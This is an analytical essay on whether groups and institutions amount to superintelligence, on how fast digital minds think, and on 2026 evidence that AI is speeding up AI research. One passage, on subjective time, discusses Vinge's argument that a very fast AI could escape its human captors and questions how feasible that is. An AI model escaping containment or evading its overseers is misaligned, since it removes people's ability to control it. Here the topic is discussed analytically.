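Boeing designs airliners that no engineer could design alone, without enhancing or emulating anyone's brain. A large and well-organised enough group might therefore become superintelligent without any new kind of mind. Some people think this happened long ago. Whether they are right depends partly on how well groups perform and partly on the meaning of "superintelligence", which Bostrom has defined in two ways.

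### Bostrom's two definitions

In 1998 Bostrom excluded companies and the scientific community from his definition of superintelligence. He accepted that they can do things no individual can, but said they are not intellects and do much worse than a single brain in many fields. For example, nobody can have a real-time conversation with the scientific community.

These are separate objections. Better organisation might fix a company's poor performance in many fields, but if a company is the wrong kind of thing to be an intellect, no improvement in its performance will make it one.

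By 2014 Bostrom no longer relied on the objection that a collective is the wrong kind of thing to be a superintelligence, since his book listed collective superintelligence as one of three forms. Companies, academic communities and humanity as a whole can all be collective intelligences, but none is a collective superintelligence, because a collective superintelligence would have to far outperform these and other current systems across many fields.

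This bar depends on the date. Bostrom tied it to the early twenty-first century and remarked that humanity today might be approaching superintelligence by the standards of the Pleistocene, when everyone lived by hunting and gathering. It also differs from his bar for a single mind, which only has to exceed human beings. A company could be far better than every individual in every field and still not qualify if other companies were nearly as good. That seems odd if "superintelligence" is meant to mark a level at which something important happens. The best defence is probably that Bostrom was interested in a newcomer that could outdo the whole existing world, including its institutions.

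Genewein and colleagues similarly exclude present institutions, because ASI as they define it must outperform large organisations of people. AISafety.info, which publishes introductions to AI safety, calls corporations strong examples of collective intelligence but superintelligent "only in a limited sense".

### The claim that superintelligence is already here

Glen Weyl, an economist at Microsoft Research, thinks superintelligence has existed for thousands of years. In a talk on 19 November 2025, covered in the Harvard Gazette's *Rethinking — and reframing — superintelligence*, he gave corporations, democracies, religions and cultures as examples, because they have capabilities "that humans do not have on their own".

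One of Weyl's cases is Kaizen, the Japanese system of continuous improvement in factories. No worker can learn everything that goes into making a car, so managers have to guess which facts about the wider process each worker most needs. Workers who have those facts can improve their own step. Weyl also emphasises common knowledge, meaning things that everyone knows and knows that everyone else knows. In "The Emperor's New Clothes", the whole crowd can see that the emperor is naked, but nobody realises that the others see it too until a child laughs.

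In *Machines, Bureaucracies, and Markets as Artificial Intelligences* (2022), Richard Danzig, a former US Secretary of the Navy, argues that people invented markets and bureaucracies to process more information than one mind can handle. Both reduce the world to narrow inputs, such as prices or boxes on a form, and then find patterns in them. But a market produces prices without a theory of why they are what they are. Danzig compares this with the astronomer Johannes Kepler, who spent years working out that planets move in ellipses but did not know why. Isaac Newton explained it two-thirds of a century later, and Danzig thinks that kind of insight remains human. He said machine learning also finds patterns without explaining them. That is hard to maintain now that AI proves theorems that had defeated specialists, but his description still fits markets.

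An essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute explains why institutions have to simplify so much. It draws on Herbert Simon, a founder of AI research who also studied organisations and thought that people build institutions because the world is too complicated for any one person to understand. A government cannot keep track of millions of people the way villagers keep track of their neighbours, so it relies on "coarse-grainings", simplified summaries such as statistics, censuses and opinion surveys. Macaques have a simpler version. Their signals of submission give the troop a rough consensus on who would beat whom in a fight, so no macaque has to remember every encounter.

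Weyl's examples show that groups have abilities their members lack. But a pub quiz team also has such abilities if each member knows about a different subject. If that were enough, superintelligence would be everywhere and the word would be of little use. Bostrom's original definition is much stricter, and it is hard for groups to meet because their abilities are uneven, many of them have no aims of their own, and they react slowly.

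### Uneven abilities

Arbital's *Corporations vs. superintelligences*, an article from a website that explained AI safety ideas, gives the most detailed case against calling companies superintelligent. It argues that a company is far better than an individual only at work that many people can do at the same time. For example, one team can design an airliner's wings while another designs its landing gear.

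By contrast, if a company the size of Microsoft had tried to beat the world champion at the board game Go in 2010, it could have let its best player choose every move, but advice from thousands of weaker colleagues would not have helped much. Similarly, Garry Kasparov won a chess game in 1999 against "the World", a team of more than 50,000 people who voted on each move over the internet.

In 2016, Google's DeepMind built a program that beat one of the world's best Go players. This makes it harder to say what companies cannot do. An organisation is still mediocre at Go if it gets credit only for what its people can work out together, but if it gets credit for everything it can build, the abilities of every future AI will also count as some organisation's abilities.

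A large university comes closer to the required breadth because it has experts who can answer questions in almost any field. But each answer is usually only as good as the person who gives it, so the university matches good specialists in many fields without greatly exceeding them. Over decades, world science does greatly exceed any individual in physics or medicine. It would be hard to argue that it does so in writing novels or consoling a friend, and Bostrom's definition explicitly includes social skills.

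### When a group has aims of its own

People often say that a company "wants" something. This could be shorthand for what its managers want, but some philosophers think it can be literally true. List (2021), in *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, sets three conditions for being an agent:

- it has states that represent how things are, which work as beliefs;
- it has states that represent how it would like things to be, which work as goals;
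- it can act on its surroundings to pursue those goals in line with those beliefs.

Christian List, who developed this account with the philosopher Philip Pettit, argues that firms, courts, churches and states can meet these conditions. Economists treat a firm as something that maximises profit, and political scientists modelled the Cold War as a game between two strategic players. If our best theories cannot explain how these groups behave without attributing beliefs and goals to them, List says, we have a provisional reason to think they really have them. The argument does not apply to every group. We gain nothing by treating the pedestrians on a street as an agent, and although workers on strike act together, List would still explain the strike by what each worker intends.

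List and Pettit's work on voting shows that a group's beliefs cannot always be whatever most of its members believe. Suppose a hospital committee will buy a machine only if it is effective, safe and affordable, and its three members disagree as follows.

| | Effective? | Safe? | Affordable? | Buy it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First member | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Second member | Yes | No | Yes | No |
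| Third member | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

Although each member's views are consistent, a majority says that the machine passes each of the three tests, and a majority also says that the hospital should not buy it. To act consistently, the committee needs some rule other than a majority vote on every question. It might vote only on the three tests and accept whatever follows, but then it will buy a machine that every member thinks it should not buy, even though the decision depends entirely on the members' opinions.

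Not everyone accepts that there is a further agent here. *The Intentional Synchronization of Individuals* (Spiegel, 2026) contrasts List and Pettit's theory with that of the psychologist Michael Tomasello, who uses experiments to describe how individuals align their intentions. An account like Tomasello's might explain a hunting party without assuming a group mind, but it has more trouble explaining the committee, whose members have not aligned their intentions. The Knight First Amendment Institute's essay says that markets, bureaucracies and democracies have nothing we could reasonably call intentions. Part of this disagreement is about how much "intention" requires. List requires only states that function as beliefs and goals, and he treats consciousness as a separate matter.

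Only some of Weyl's examples can meet List's conditions for agency. A corporation, a democratic state or an organised church can be an agent, but a culture cannot, because it has no procedure for settling what it believes or deciding what to do. Market prices combine a great deal of information, but a market has no goals, and Danzig quotes a description of markets as "mindless and purposeless". A market may set prices better than any person could but still be unable to switch to another problem.

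Being an agent does not make a group intelligent, either. In 1987 the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* sank in the English Channel, killing almost 200 people. The inquiry found sloppiness at every level of the ferry company, but the courts found no individual responsible to a degree that seemed to match the disaster. List uses the case to argue that we should hold companies themselves responsible. The case also shows that an organisation can be more careless than any one of its members.

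### Slow responses

*Superintelligence 5* gives the example of someone stealing chewing gum from Target, the American chain of shops. An employee may try to stop the thief, and does so about as quickly as anyone protecting their own gum. But the company does no new thinking in those few seconds, because it decided months or years earlier how to train staff and where to put them. It probably made those decisions much more cleverly than one person would have, but if the thief tries something new, the employee has to improvise alone.

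Kaizen works the same way, since managers decide in advance what each worker should know. This is an effective way to work around slowness in a factory, where similar problems come up every day, but it is much less useful in a conversation or a crisis.

Adding people does not make a group react faster. Someone who thought ten times as fast would find a fact on the internet in about a tenth of the time. Ten people searching separately would find it only a little sooner than one, because they would still have to wait for the luckiest of them to come across it. Arbital's summary is that speed "does not parallelize", so a company has no basic speed advantage over the people in it.

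### Experiments on group intelligence

People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, and psychologists call whatever the tests have in common general intelligence. In *Evidence for a Collective Intelligence Factor in the Performance of Human Groups*, Woolley, Chabris and colleagues (2010) looked for the same pattern in groups. They put 699 people into groups of two to five and gave each group a range of tasks.

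In Woolley and colleagues' first study, 40 groups of three worked together for up to five hours. They solved visual puzzles, brainstormed, made moral judgements, planned a shopping trip and typed a text together, and then played draughts (checkers) against a computer. Groups that did well on one task tended to do well on the others. A single statistical factor, which the researchers called c, accounted for 43% of the variation in scores, and the next factor for 18%. In tests of individuals, the first factor usually accounts for 30% to 50%.

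The 43% reflects only a weak relationship between the groups' scores on different tasks. Even if five tasks were uncorrelated, the largest factor would account for at least 20% of the variation. The average correlation between the groups' tasks was 0.28, and five tasks that all correlate at that level produce a first factor of (1 + 4 × 0.28)/5, or about 42%. At that correlation, a group's score on one task explains only about 8% of the variation in another.

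More impressively, c predicted the groups' results at a new task, draughts, with a correlation of 0.52. The correlation was only 0.18 for the members' average intelligence and 0.13 for the intelligence of the cleverest member, and neither was statistically significant. A second study of 152 groups found much the same pattern. Its final task was an architectural design problem, which 63 other people also did alone. Intelligence predicted how well people did alone (a correlation of 0.33), but a group's average intelligence did not significantly predict how well the group did.

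Groups had a higher c if their members were good at judging emotions from photographs of eyes (r = 0.26) and a lower c if a few people did most of the talking (r = −0.41, in the subset that wore recording badges). Groups with more women also had a higher c (r = 0.23), largely because women in the sample did better on the eyes test.

The study design may partly explain the weak result for individual intelligence. When researchers assign people to groups at random, more and less intelligent members partly cancel out. The average intelligence of groups of three varies only about 58% as much as the intelligence of individuals, so there is less variation from which to predict anything.

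In 2017, Marcus Credé and Garett Howardson reanalysed data from several such experiments and found little support for a single general factor. One of their concerns was that a few groups making little effort would do badly at every task, which would make unrelated tasks look related. In the same year, Timothy Bates and Shivani Gupta ran three studies with 312 people. Individual IQ accounted for about 80% of the differences between their groups, and they found no benefit from equal turn-taking or from having more women.

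The largest response was *Quantifying collective intelligence in human groups* (Riedl, Kim and colleagues, 2021), which combined 22 studies covering 5,279 people in 1,356 groups. It again found strong support for a general factor, which also predicted how groups did on tasks outside the original set. How well a group worked together was the best predictor, about twice as important as its members' skill. The study was not an independent check, because its team included Woolley and Thomas Malone, who had both worked on the 2010 paper. But it used far more data than the critics had, and it gave individual skill a clearer role than the 2010 paper did, which brings it somewhat closer to Bates and Gupta's view.

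Kommol, Riedl and Woolley (2025) later reanalysed the same 22 studies in *The Structure of Collective Intelligence*. They found that a hierarchy containing three more specific factors fit the data well, and they interpret these factors as collective memory, attention and reasoning. Group intelligence is therefore probably real but less unified than the term "c factor" suggests.

These studies mostly explain why some small groups do better than others. They do not show how far a group can exceed an individual, which matters more for superintelligence. AI Impacts' *Coordinated human action as example of superhuman intelligence* collects experiments on that question, most of them much older. In 1932 Marjorie Shaw found that groups of four solved puzzles much more often than individuals did. People seldom rejected their own bad ideas, but other group members rejected them. In 1938 Thorndike found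 that groups were better than individuals at completing vocabulary tests and limericks and at solving crosswords, but not at making crosswords. In 1952 Taylor and Faust found that groups beat individuals at a version of twenty questions, but groups of four did no better than pairs.

Thorndike's exception may arise because making a crossword is harder to divide among people than solving one. Solvers can each take a different clue, but someone making a crossword has to fit every word to the others, which is easier for one person who can keep the whole grid in mind.

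### Why extra people add less and less

In his 2014 book, Bostrom imagines a planet called MegaEarth, with our technology but a million times our population. If one person in ten billion is a genius like Newton or Einstein, MegaEarth would have about 700,000 of them alive at once. He expected MegaEarth to progress much faster than our planet, and it probably would, but not a million times faster.

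Communication is part of the reason. A group of n people contains n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so 10 people have 45 possible conversations and 100 people have 4,950. Organisations avoid most of these by using a hierarchy, but messages then pass through more people. If every manager has ten people below them, news from one of 10,000 front-line workers goes through three managers before it reaches the chief executive. Each manager shortens the news and may leave out whatever makes them look bad.

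Each conversation is also slow. If Zheng and Meister are right that people express themselves at about 10 bits per second, an hour of uninterrupted talk conveys about 4.5 kilobytes. An engineer who has thought about a problem for years can pass on only a sketch of it in a meeting. Parts of the engineer's own brain exchange far more information every second than the whole meeting conveys.

Some work can't be divided at all. The computer engineer Gene Amdahl gave the standard formula in the 1960s for processors, and it applies equally well to people. If a share p of a job can be split evenly among n workers and the rest has to happen in sequence, the job gets faster by a factor of

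S(n) = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/n).

If 90% of a job can be divided, ten people finish it about five times as fast as one person, and a hundred people about nine times as fast. No number of people can do it more than ten times as fast. These figures assume that coordinating people takes no time.

People's mistakes limit a group even when they do not need to talk. The average of many guesses is usually better than a single guess, because random errors cancel out. But people who read the same newspapers or went to the same schools make some of the same errors. If each guess has an error variance σ², and the errors of any two people have a correlation ρ, then the variance of the average is

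σ² × (ρ + (1 − ρ)/n).

Averaging the estimates of 100 people reduces the typical error to a tenth of one person's if their errors are independent. If the errors have a correlation of 0.25, the typical error falls only to about half, and averaging a billion people's estimates would hardly do better. A group therefore gains more by adding someone who thinks differently than by adding ten more people like its existing members.

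Science may be the best real-world test of how intelligence grows with the number of people. One reader of *Superintelligence 5* used four lists of important advances to estimate that advances per scientist fell by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000 between 1800 and 2000. The number of journals rose by about the same factor, and the number of scientists probably did too, so the total number of important advances hardly changed. The reader attributed the decline to limited attention. Each scientist can read only so many papers and mostly reads those that others already cite, so most of the work in a growing field goes unnoticed.

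Others had a simpler explanation, that earlier scientists had already made the easy discoveries. A physicist who worked on graphene, a sheet of carbon one atom thick, described how this happened there within a few years. The experiments that won the Nobel Prize were fairly simple, but before long a publishable experiment required stacking several perfectly clean layers and attaching wires at exact positions. The argument about attention also seems to imply that science would keep its present pace if it shrank to its size in the 1700s, which the physicist doubted.

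The estimate is not very reliable, because someone who compiles a list of great discoveries may choose a similar number for each decade however many there were. But the two explanations have different consequences. If attention is the problem, reorganising science could produce enormous gains without making anybody cleverer, whereas if discoveries are getting harder, any superintelligence would face the same problem.

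The members of a group also want different things. Arbital notes that an executive may turn down a profitable plan for fear of personal legal trouble. If a company did something as ruthless as assassinating a rival's chief executive, the people who took the risk would receive only part of the benefit. Conflicting aims can also make groups grow for no good reason. In the satirical essay that introduced Parkinson's law, the historian C. Northcote Parkinson pointed out that the number of large British warships in service fell by two-thirds between 1914 and 1928, while the number of Admiralty officials rose by 78%. He thought that officials like to have more subordinates, who then make work for one another. Conflicting aims don't always restrain a group, as the tobacco companies show, but even those companies employed people who would have objected to some plans.

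These limits help explain why organisations have not had an intelligence explosion. A company can rearrange its people, train them and buy them better tools, but none of this changes how their brains work. This seems to limit how far Good's argument applies to organisations, even though a better company could be better at designing companies. Arbital adds that most companies show little interest in improving how they think, and that those that try often end up with more rules and meetings.

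### Networks, markets and AI partners

Better ways of connecting people can overcome some of these limits. In 2009 the mathematician Timothy Gowers invited anybody to use the comments on his blog to help find a new proof of a difficult theorem. Over 37 days, 27 people wrote about 800 comments and essentially found a proof. This worked partly because one person could read everything. 27,000 people commenting at the same rate would have written about 800,000 comments, and nobody could have followed the argument.

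Software can help with this by summarising what people say. Weyl's example is Polis, a tool that the Taiwanese government has used in public debates. It shows people how posts fit into different clusters of opinion and what apparently opposed ideas have in common. This gives a large group a rough picture of its own opinions, though it is far from Vinge's network that wakes up.

Prediction markets deal with conflicting aims by paying people to be right. Traders buy and sell a contract that pays, say, $1 if a product launches on time, so a price of 70 cents implies a chance of about 70%. Bo Cowgill and Eric Zitzewitz (2015) studied such markets inside Google, Ford and a third company. The markets' forecasts had a mean squared error up to 25% lower than the companies' other forecasts. This makes the typical error up to about 13% smaller, which is a useful but modest gain. Few companies run these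 markets, and Arbital suggests this is because the results often embarrass overconfident managers.

Markets are also better at judging plans than at making them. A commenter on AI Impacts' article points out that nobody knows how to get a market to design a nuclear power station. Traders could estimate whether a design would work, but somebody would have to produce it first. The same commenter observes that a company's share price often jumps when it dismisses a bad chief executive. Investors had recognised the mistake for years before the company corrected it.

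AI may now help a small group more than another person would. *The Cybernetic Teammate* (Dell'Acqua et al., 2025) reports an experiment with 776 professionals at Procter & Gamble. They worked on real product-development problems, alone or in pairs of one commercial and one technical specialist, with or without an AI assistant. Proposals from pairs without AI were 0.24 standard deviations better than those from individuals without AI. Against the same baseline, proposals were 0.37 standard deviations better from individuals with AI and 0.39 better from pairs with AI.

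On average, the AI helped people more than a colleague did, and people who already had the AI gained almost nothing from also having a colleague. But pairs with AI were the most likely to produce a proposal in the top 10%, so the second person may matter more for exceptional work than for ordinary work.

A group of people and AI can also do worse than its best member. In a 2024 meta-analysis of 106 experiments, Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone found that people working with AI did worse, on average, than the better of the two working alone. Working together tended to improve results when the person was better than the AI and worsen them when the AI was better, presumably because people overruled good advice. AI has improved much since those experiments, so people working with it will increasingly need to know when not to overrule it.

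## Speed of thought

Faster hardware speeds up a digital mind, whereas adding people to a group does not make it react faster. People usually put this advantage at a factor of millions, which greatly overstates how much faster a digital mind would think.

### Neurons and chips

A neuron fires at most about 200 times per second, while an ordinary processor's clock ticks about two billion times per second. The fastest nerve fibres carry signals at about 120 metres per second, while light travels at 300 million metres per second. *Superintelligence 5* gives Bostrom's figures for these ratios as ten million for components and about two million for communication between them.

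The first ratio is misleading because a clock tick involves much less work than a neuron's firing. A neuron combines signals from thousands of others before it fires, and billions of neurons do this at the same time. A large AI chip performs many thousands of small calculations per tick, but a brain has roughly 100 trillion connections.

In the early 1980s the computer scientists Jerome Feldman and Dana Ballard pointed out that the brain does quick tasks in few sequential steps. A person recognises a face in about half a second, and a neuron needs about five milliseconds to respond, so recognition involves at most 100 steps in a row. A 2 GHz chip that could do each step in a single tick would finish in 50 nanoseconds, ten million times faster. But each of the brain's steps may involve millions of neurons. If the chip needs a million ticks for each step, it is only ten times faster than the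 brain, and if it needs ten million, it is no faster.

Distance also limits how fast a digital mind can think. During one tick of a 2 GHz clock, light travels 15 centimetres, roughly the length of a human brain. A signal crossing a 100-metre data hall takes more than 600 ticks, so a very large digital mind would spend much of its time waiting for signals between its distant parts, unless its designers kept most communication between nearby processors.

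### Words per second

A fairer measure is how many words one train of thought produces per second. Language models write in tokens, which are words or pieces of words and average about three-quarters of an English word. In 2025, large commercial models typically wrote 50 to 200 tokens per second, and specialised chips ran some models at more than 1,000.

At 100 tokens per second, a model writes 75 words per second. People speak at about 2.5 words per second, so the model is about 30 times faster, or 300 times faster on the specialised chips. The ratio is similar when measured in bits. If a token carries about four bits, the model produces 400 bits per second, compared with the 10 that Zheng and Meister estimated for people.

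Even 30 may be too high, because people think faster than they talk. In 1990 the psychologist Rodney Korba asked people to solve problems silently and then spell out in full what they had said to themselves. He estimated that their inner speech ran at the equivalent of about 4,000 words per minute, or 67 words per second, which is close to the model's 75. Estimates based on what people remember thinking are not very reliable, but inner speech is clearly more compressed than spoken language.

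Long written reasoning can also cancel a model's speed advantage. Suppose a person solves a puzzle in one minute and a model needs 6,000 tokens of reasoning to solve it. At 100 tokens per second, the model also takes one minute. The best measure of speed would be how long each takes to finish the same task to the same standard, and the results would vary enormously by task. A model can summarise a long contract far faster than a lawyer could, but it may spend hours on a software problem that an engineer who knows the program could fix in ten minutes.

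### What limits the speed of current models

A language model generates text one token at a time. It runs a calculation through all of its layers, picks a token, adds it to the text and starts again. It cannot start calculating the hundredth token until it has the ninety-ninth, because each token depends on the ones before it.

Language models can read much faster than they write, because the whole text is available from the start and the chips can process many words at once. Genewein and colleagues note that current models can read several books within seconds. At 100 tokens per second, a model would need more than 20 minutes to write a single book.

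Most of the time goes on fetching data. A model's weights usually sit in memory next to the processor, and the processor has to fetch every weight it uses for each new token. If W is the number of bytes it must fetch per token and B is the number of bytes the memory can deliver per second, then

tokens per second ≤ B/W.

For example, a model might use 100 billion one-byte weights to produce each token, on a chip whose memory delivers eight trillion bytes per second, as the best AI chips did in 2025. One train of thought could then produce at most 80 tokens per second. The processor could do the arithmetic far faster, but it is idle most of the time while weights are fetched from memory. Operators use this idle time by applying each fetched weight to many users' conversations, which increases the total number of tokens per second without speeding up any single conversation.

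Engineers can raise the limit in several ways. They can split the weights among eight chips so that each fetches only an eighth of them, but the chips then have to keep exchanging results. They can store the weights on the processor itself, where access is much faster but space is scarce and expensive. They can also have a small, fast model draft several tokens, which the large model then checks all at once, the same way it processes a prompt. This helps most with predictable text, where the drafts are usually right.

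Genewein and colleagues distinguish between speeding up thought through faster sequential computation (depth) and through more parallel computation (breadth). Breadth is fairly easy to add by buying more chips, while adding depth usually takes better chips or a better design.

An emulated brain could be slower still. Each chip in the design from Zanichelli and colleagues would hold 288 gigabytes of the brain's state. Reading all of it once, at eight trillion bytes per second, takes 36 milliseconds. If the emulation had to read everything for each millisecond of brain time, it would run 36 times slower than the living person. Most connections are idle at any moment, and a program that skipped them might run at normal speed or faster. But the thousandfold speed-up that Hanson assumed would need much better memory, much more hardware or both.

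### Subjective time

If a mind runs k times faster than a human one, a year of its thinking takes 1/k of a calendar year. At a thousandfold speed-up, that is 8.8 hours. Everything outside the mind also seems slower to it by the same factor.

| Speed-up | A year of thought takes | A one-second wait feels like | A London–New York round trip by cable feels like |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 12 days | 30 seconds | 2 seconds |
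| 1,000 | 8.8 hours | 17 minutes | 1 minute |
| 1,000,000 | 32 seconds | 12 days | 16 hours |

A mind running a thousand times faster than a human one would experience a one-minute wait for a person's answer as almost 17 hours, so it would probably ask people few questions. Bostrom suggested that fast minds might cope with this slowness partly by having very small bodies, which can move quickly, or by living in virtual worlds. Genewein and colleagues describe a scenario of Hutter's in which minds inside such a world might notice an intelligence explosion only as the physical world slowing down.

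Vinge argued that people could not keep a mind locked up if it thought a million times faster than they do. He asked readers to imagine being imprisoned by captors that slow. He thought the prisoner would surely find a way out over a period of years, each of which would last 32 seconds for the captors. This is a good reason not to rely on reacting in time, but a prisoner also needs information. If a captor typed ten characters per second, the prisoner would receive about one letter per day, and many years of thought about so little text might not be enough to escape.

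### Lawrence's embodiment factor

Neil Lawrence worries that digital minds might never need to form deep models of the world because they can communicate so fast. He bases this on a ratio he calls the embodiment factor, which is a system's internal processing capacity divided by the rate at which it can take in and give out information. A common rough guess is that a brain performs 10^15 operations per second. If it expresses 10 bits per second, it performs 10^14 operations per bit. A chip with the same processing rate and a network connection of 400 billion bits per second performs only 2,500 operations per bit.

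Two computers can send each other an entire file, but a speaker who can send only a few bits has to choose them well by working out what the listener already knows and will infer. The listener has to reconstruct everything the speaker left out, so both need good models and compact abstractions.

The argument is persuasive about people, but it fits language models less well than it fits computers in general. A model that uses 100 billion weights performs about 200 billion operations to produce one token, and choosing one token from a vocabulary of 100,000 conveys at most 17 bits. That is more than ten billion operations per bit, which is much closer to the figure for a person than to the figure for a chip. The model's bottleneck is less restrictive than ours, though, because it keeps intermediate results from earlier tokens. Still, if Lawrence is right that bottlenecks produce abstractions,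 writing slowly, one token at a time, could be one reason these models handle human abstractions so well. Models that could think without words might then be faster but lose some of that ability.

### Whether speed can replace quality

Vinge doubted that speed alone would amount to much. "Imagine running a dog mind at very high speed," he wrote, and asked whether a thousand years of a dog's life would add up to any human insight. This seems very unlikely, because a dog lacks whatever abilities it would need to start learning algebra, for example.

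Chess shows how little extra speed can help when judgement doesn't improve. A typical position has about 35 legal moves. A player who examined every possible sequence of moves would see only about four moves further ahead (counting each side's moves separately) after becoming a million times faster, because 35^4 is about 1.5 million. A strong player looks much further ahead by ignoring nearly all the moves.

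However, unlike dogs, people can write down what they have learned, invent better methods and build tools that do things people cannot. Bostrom's distinction between direct and indirect reach relies on this. Running a physicist's mind faster would not let it grasp an idea that is permanently beyond the physicist, so that idea is outside its direct reach. But the fast physicist might spend a subjective century learning to build a mind that could grasp the idea, which would put it within the physicist's indirect reach, something a dog practically lacks.

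*Superintelligence 5* suggests that a fast mind can do anything a comparable group can do, and at least as well, because it doesn't need to divide the work or hold meetings. Groups have the advantage of members who know different things and think differently, but a fast mind could try different approaches one after another. That seems right if it can change its approach. People who have spent decades on one theory often struggle to do this, and speeding them up would not make them more flexible.

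Vinge thought that a mind whose capacity never grew would look more like "a repeating tape loop" than a person after a few thousand years. A mind running a thousand times faster would reach that point within a few calendar years.

Current AI models usually solve harder problems when they can write more tokens before answering, so extra thinking time does improve results. But it has not made models good at every task. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes tests in which METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, asked models to design new AI evaluations. METR's staff judged none of the designs useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A model that produces mostly useless designs 30 times faster than a person could is not much help unless someone can easily pick out the rare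 good one.

### Thinking and waiting

Fast minds speed up a project only if thinking is what takes the time. Amdahl's law, which limits how much a large team can achieve, applies here too. With p as the share of a project's time that goes on thinking, and s as how many times faster the thinking becomes, the overall speed-up is

S = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s).

Suppose a ten-year project consists of nine years of thinking and one year of waiting for experiments. With p = 0.9 and s = 100, S is about 9, so the project takes about 13 months, 12 of them spent waiting. Making the thinking another hundred times faster would save less than five weeks. If only half of the original time was thinking, faster thinking could at most halve the total.

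Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired* magazine, made the best-known version of this objection in a 2008 essay. He used the word "thinkism" for the belief that intelligence alone can solve problems such as ageing. He argued that even a very intelligent mind would need experiments to find out how living things work, and those experiments take time. A mind that thinks a thousand times faster than ours would still have to wait 20 years to see whether a treatment prevents dementia over 20 years.

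Vinge had offered a partial answer 15 years earlier. He pointed out that natural selection solves problems by trying things out on real animals, while people can try them in their heads and so solve many problems thousands of times faster. Thinking has already replaced many experiments, and better thinking might replace more. Engineers now test aircraft designs on computers before building them, which is possible because they know the equations for airflow. Nobody has equally good equations for an ageing human body, and getting them would take a lot of the experiments that Kelly had in mind.

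A clever scientist can also learn more from each experiment. In the dementia trial, researchers might find a change in the blood after six months that reliably predicts who will be ill in 20 years. Amdahl's law leaves out this possibility because it treats the waiting time as fixed. Kelly is right that there will be some waiting, but nobody knows how much of the current waiting is unavoidable.

His objection hardly applies to pure mathematics, which may be part of the reason AI has advanced so quickly there, but it applies very strongly to research on human ageing. AI research is somewhere in between. Its experiments run on computers, so they don't need patients or a growing season, but training a large model still takes weeks and uses chips that other experiments could have used.

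### Evidence from AI research in 2026

The most direct evidence comes from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which draws on internal data and staff interviews, METR estimated that Anthropic had been improving its models 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as between March 2024 and October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). The estimate is based on an index that combines many benchmarks.

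Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports how much the estimate depends on the analysis. Other reasonable choices gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration, but called that judgement substantially uncertain. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot check the reasoning.

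If AI did double the pace, it must have sped up the researchers by much more than a factor of two. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works through the numbers:

1. A model's capabilities depend on the computing power used to train it and on the efficiency of the algorithms. If only the algorithms improve faster, they have to improve about two to three times faster to double overall progress.
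2. Finding better algorithms takes both researchers' work and computing power for experiments. Cotra assumes that the two matter equally, so that research output is proportional to √(labour × compute). With the same compute, labour has to increase by the square of two to three, or about four to nine times.
3. Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, so keeping up the new pace takes still more labour. Cotra's final guess is about ten times.

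Anthropic's staff informally put their own speed-up at about 12 times. With a tenfold speed-up, it is as if a researcher lived through ten days for every day that passed outside. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was not involved in the assessment, stresses that this is different from giving each researcher nine colleagues. By this estimate, making the people ten times faster made the whole process only twice as fast.

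Amdahl's law gives the same result if researchers' work accounted for about 56% of the original time. But under that law, making researchers a hundred times faster would raise the overall speed-up only from 2 to 2.2, and the speed-up could never exceed 2.25 however fast they became. If the overall speed-up instead keeps doubling each time labour grows tenfold, it would reach 4.

Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, takes the doubling as evidence against economists who expected a lack of computing power to hold researchers back almost immediately, though he still thinks it could do so a bit later. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI improves AI), reports that METR saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration. Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, the part that would help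 most in deciding between the two predictions.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) found that the company's staff were writing code faster and running more experiments than before, although the company also had more computing power. OpenAI expected the tasks that are hardest to automate to take up a growing share of researchers' effort, as Amdahl's law predicts. More than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention.

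A second OpenAI report with the same main title followed in November. According to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), agents completed 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours without help in October, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the success rate rose from 13% to 35%. Some of the improvement may come from researchers getting better at choosing what to delegate. Agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs, but only 25% at writing the code that serves models to users. Researchers still complained about the agents' judgement, though they said OpenAI's coding agent had helped produce key insights for the company's newest model, GPT-6.2 Astra.

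Google DeepMind, by contrast, said in October that it had seen no significant speed-up in its own progress, even though AI wrote most of its production code, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). People still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. The lack of speed-up is roughly what one would expect if writing code had never been the slow part. By late November, however, *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* in The News International (2026) reported that Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the lab's leaders, called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in recent gains. Either the situation changed within weeks or the two statements use different standards.

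Benchmarks suggest that AI is improving faster, at least at some things. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report that the length of tasks models can complete with a 50% success rate is doubling about every 3.6 months and has reached as much as 27 hours. Task length here is the time a skilled person would need, so it measures how much work a task involves, not how long the model takes.

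*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) discusses OpenAI's published measurements of how badly 13 of its models predict the next token in a set of the company's own code that they were not trained on. The error fell by about 0.022 per year until early 2026 and by about 0.156 per year after that, roughly seven times as fast. A graph of error against date cannot show how much of this change came from better ideas and how much from larger training runs, and predicting code is only one skill.

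Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found faster progress on three of four measures, mostly in programming and mathematics. Computers can check answers automatically in both fields, which makes it much easier to train models in them. Progress may have sped up less in fields where people can't quickly tell a good answer from a bad one.

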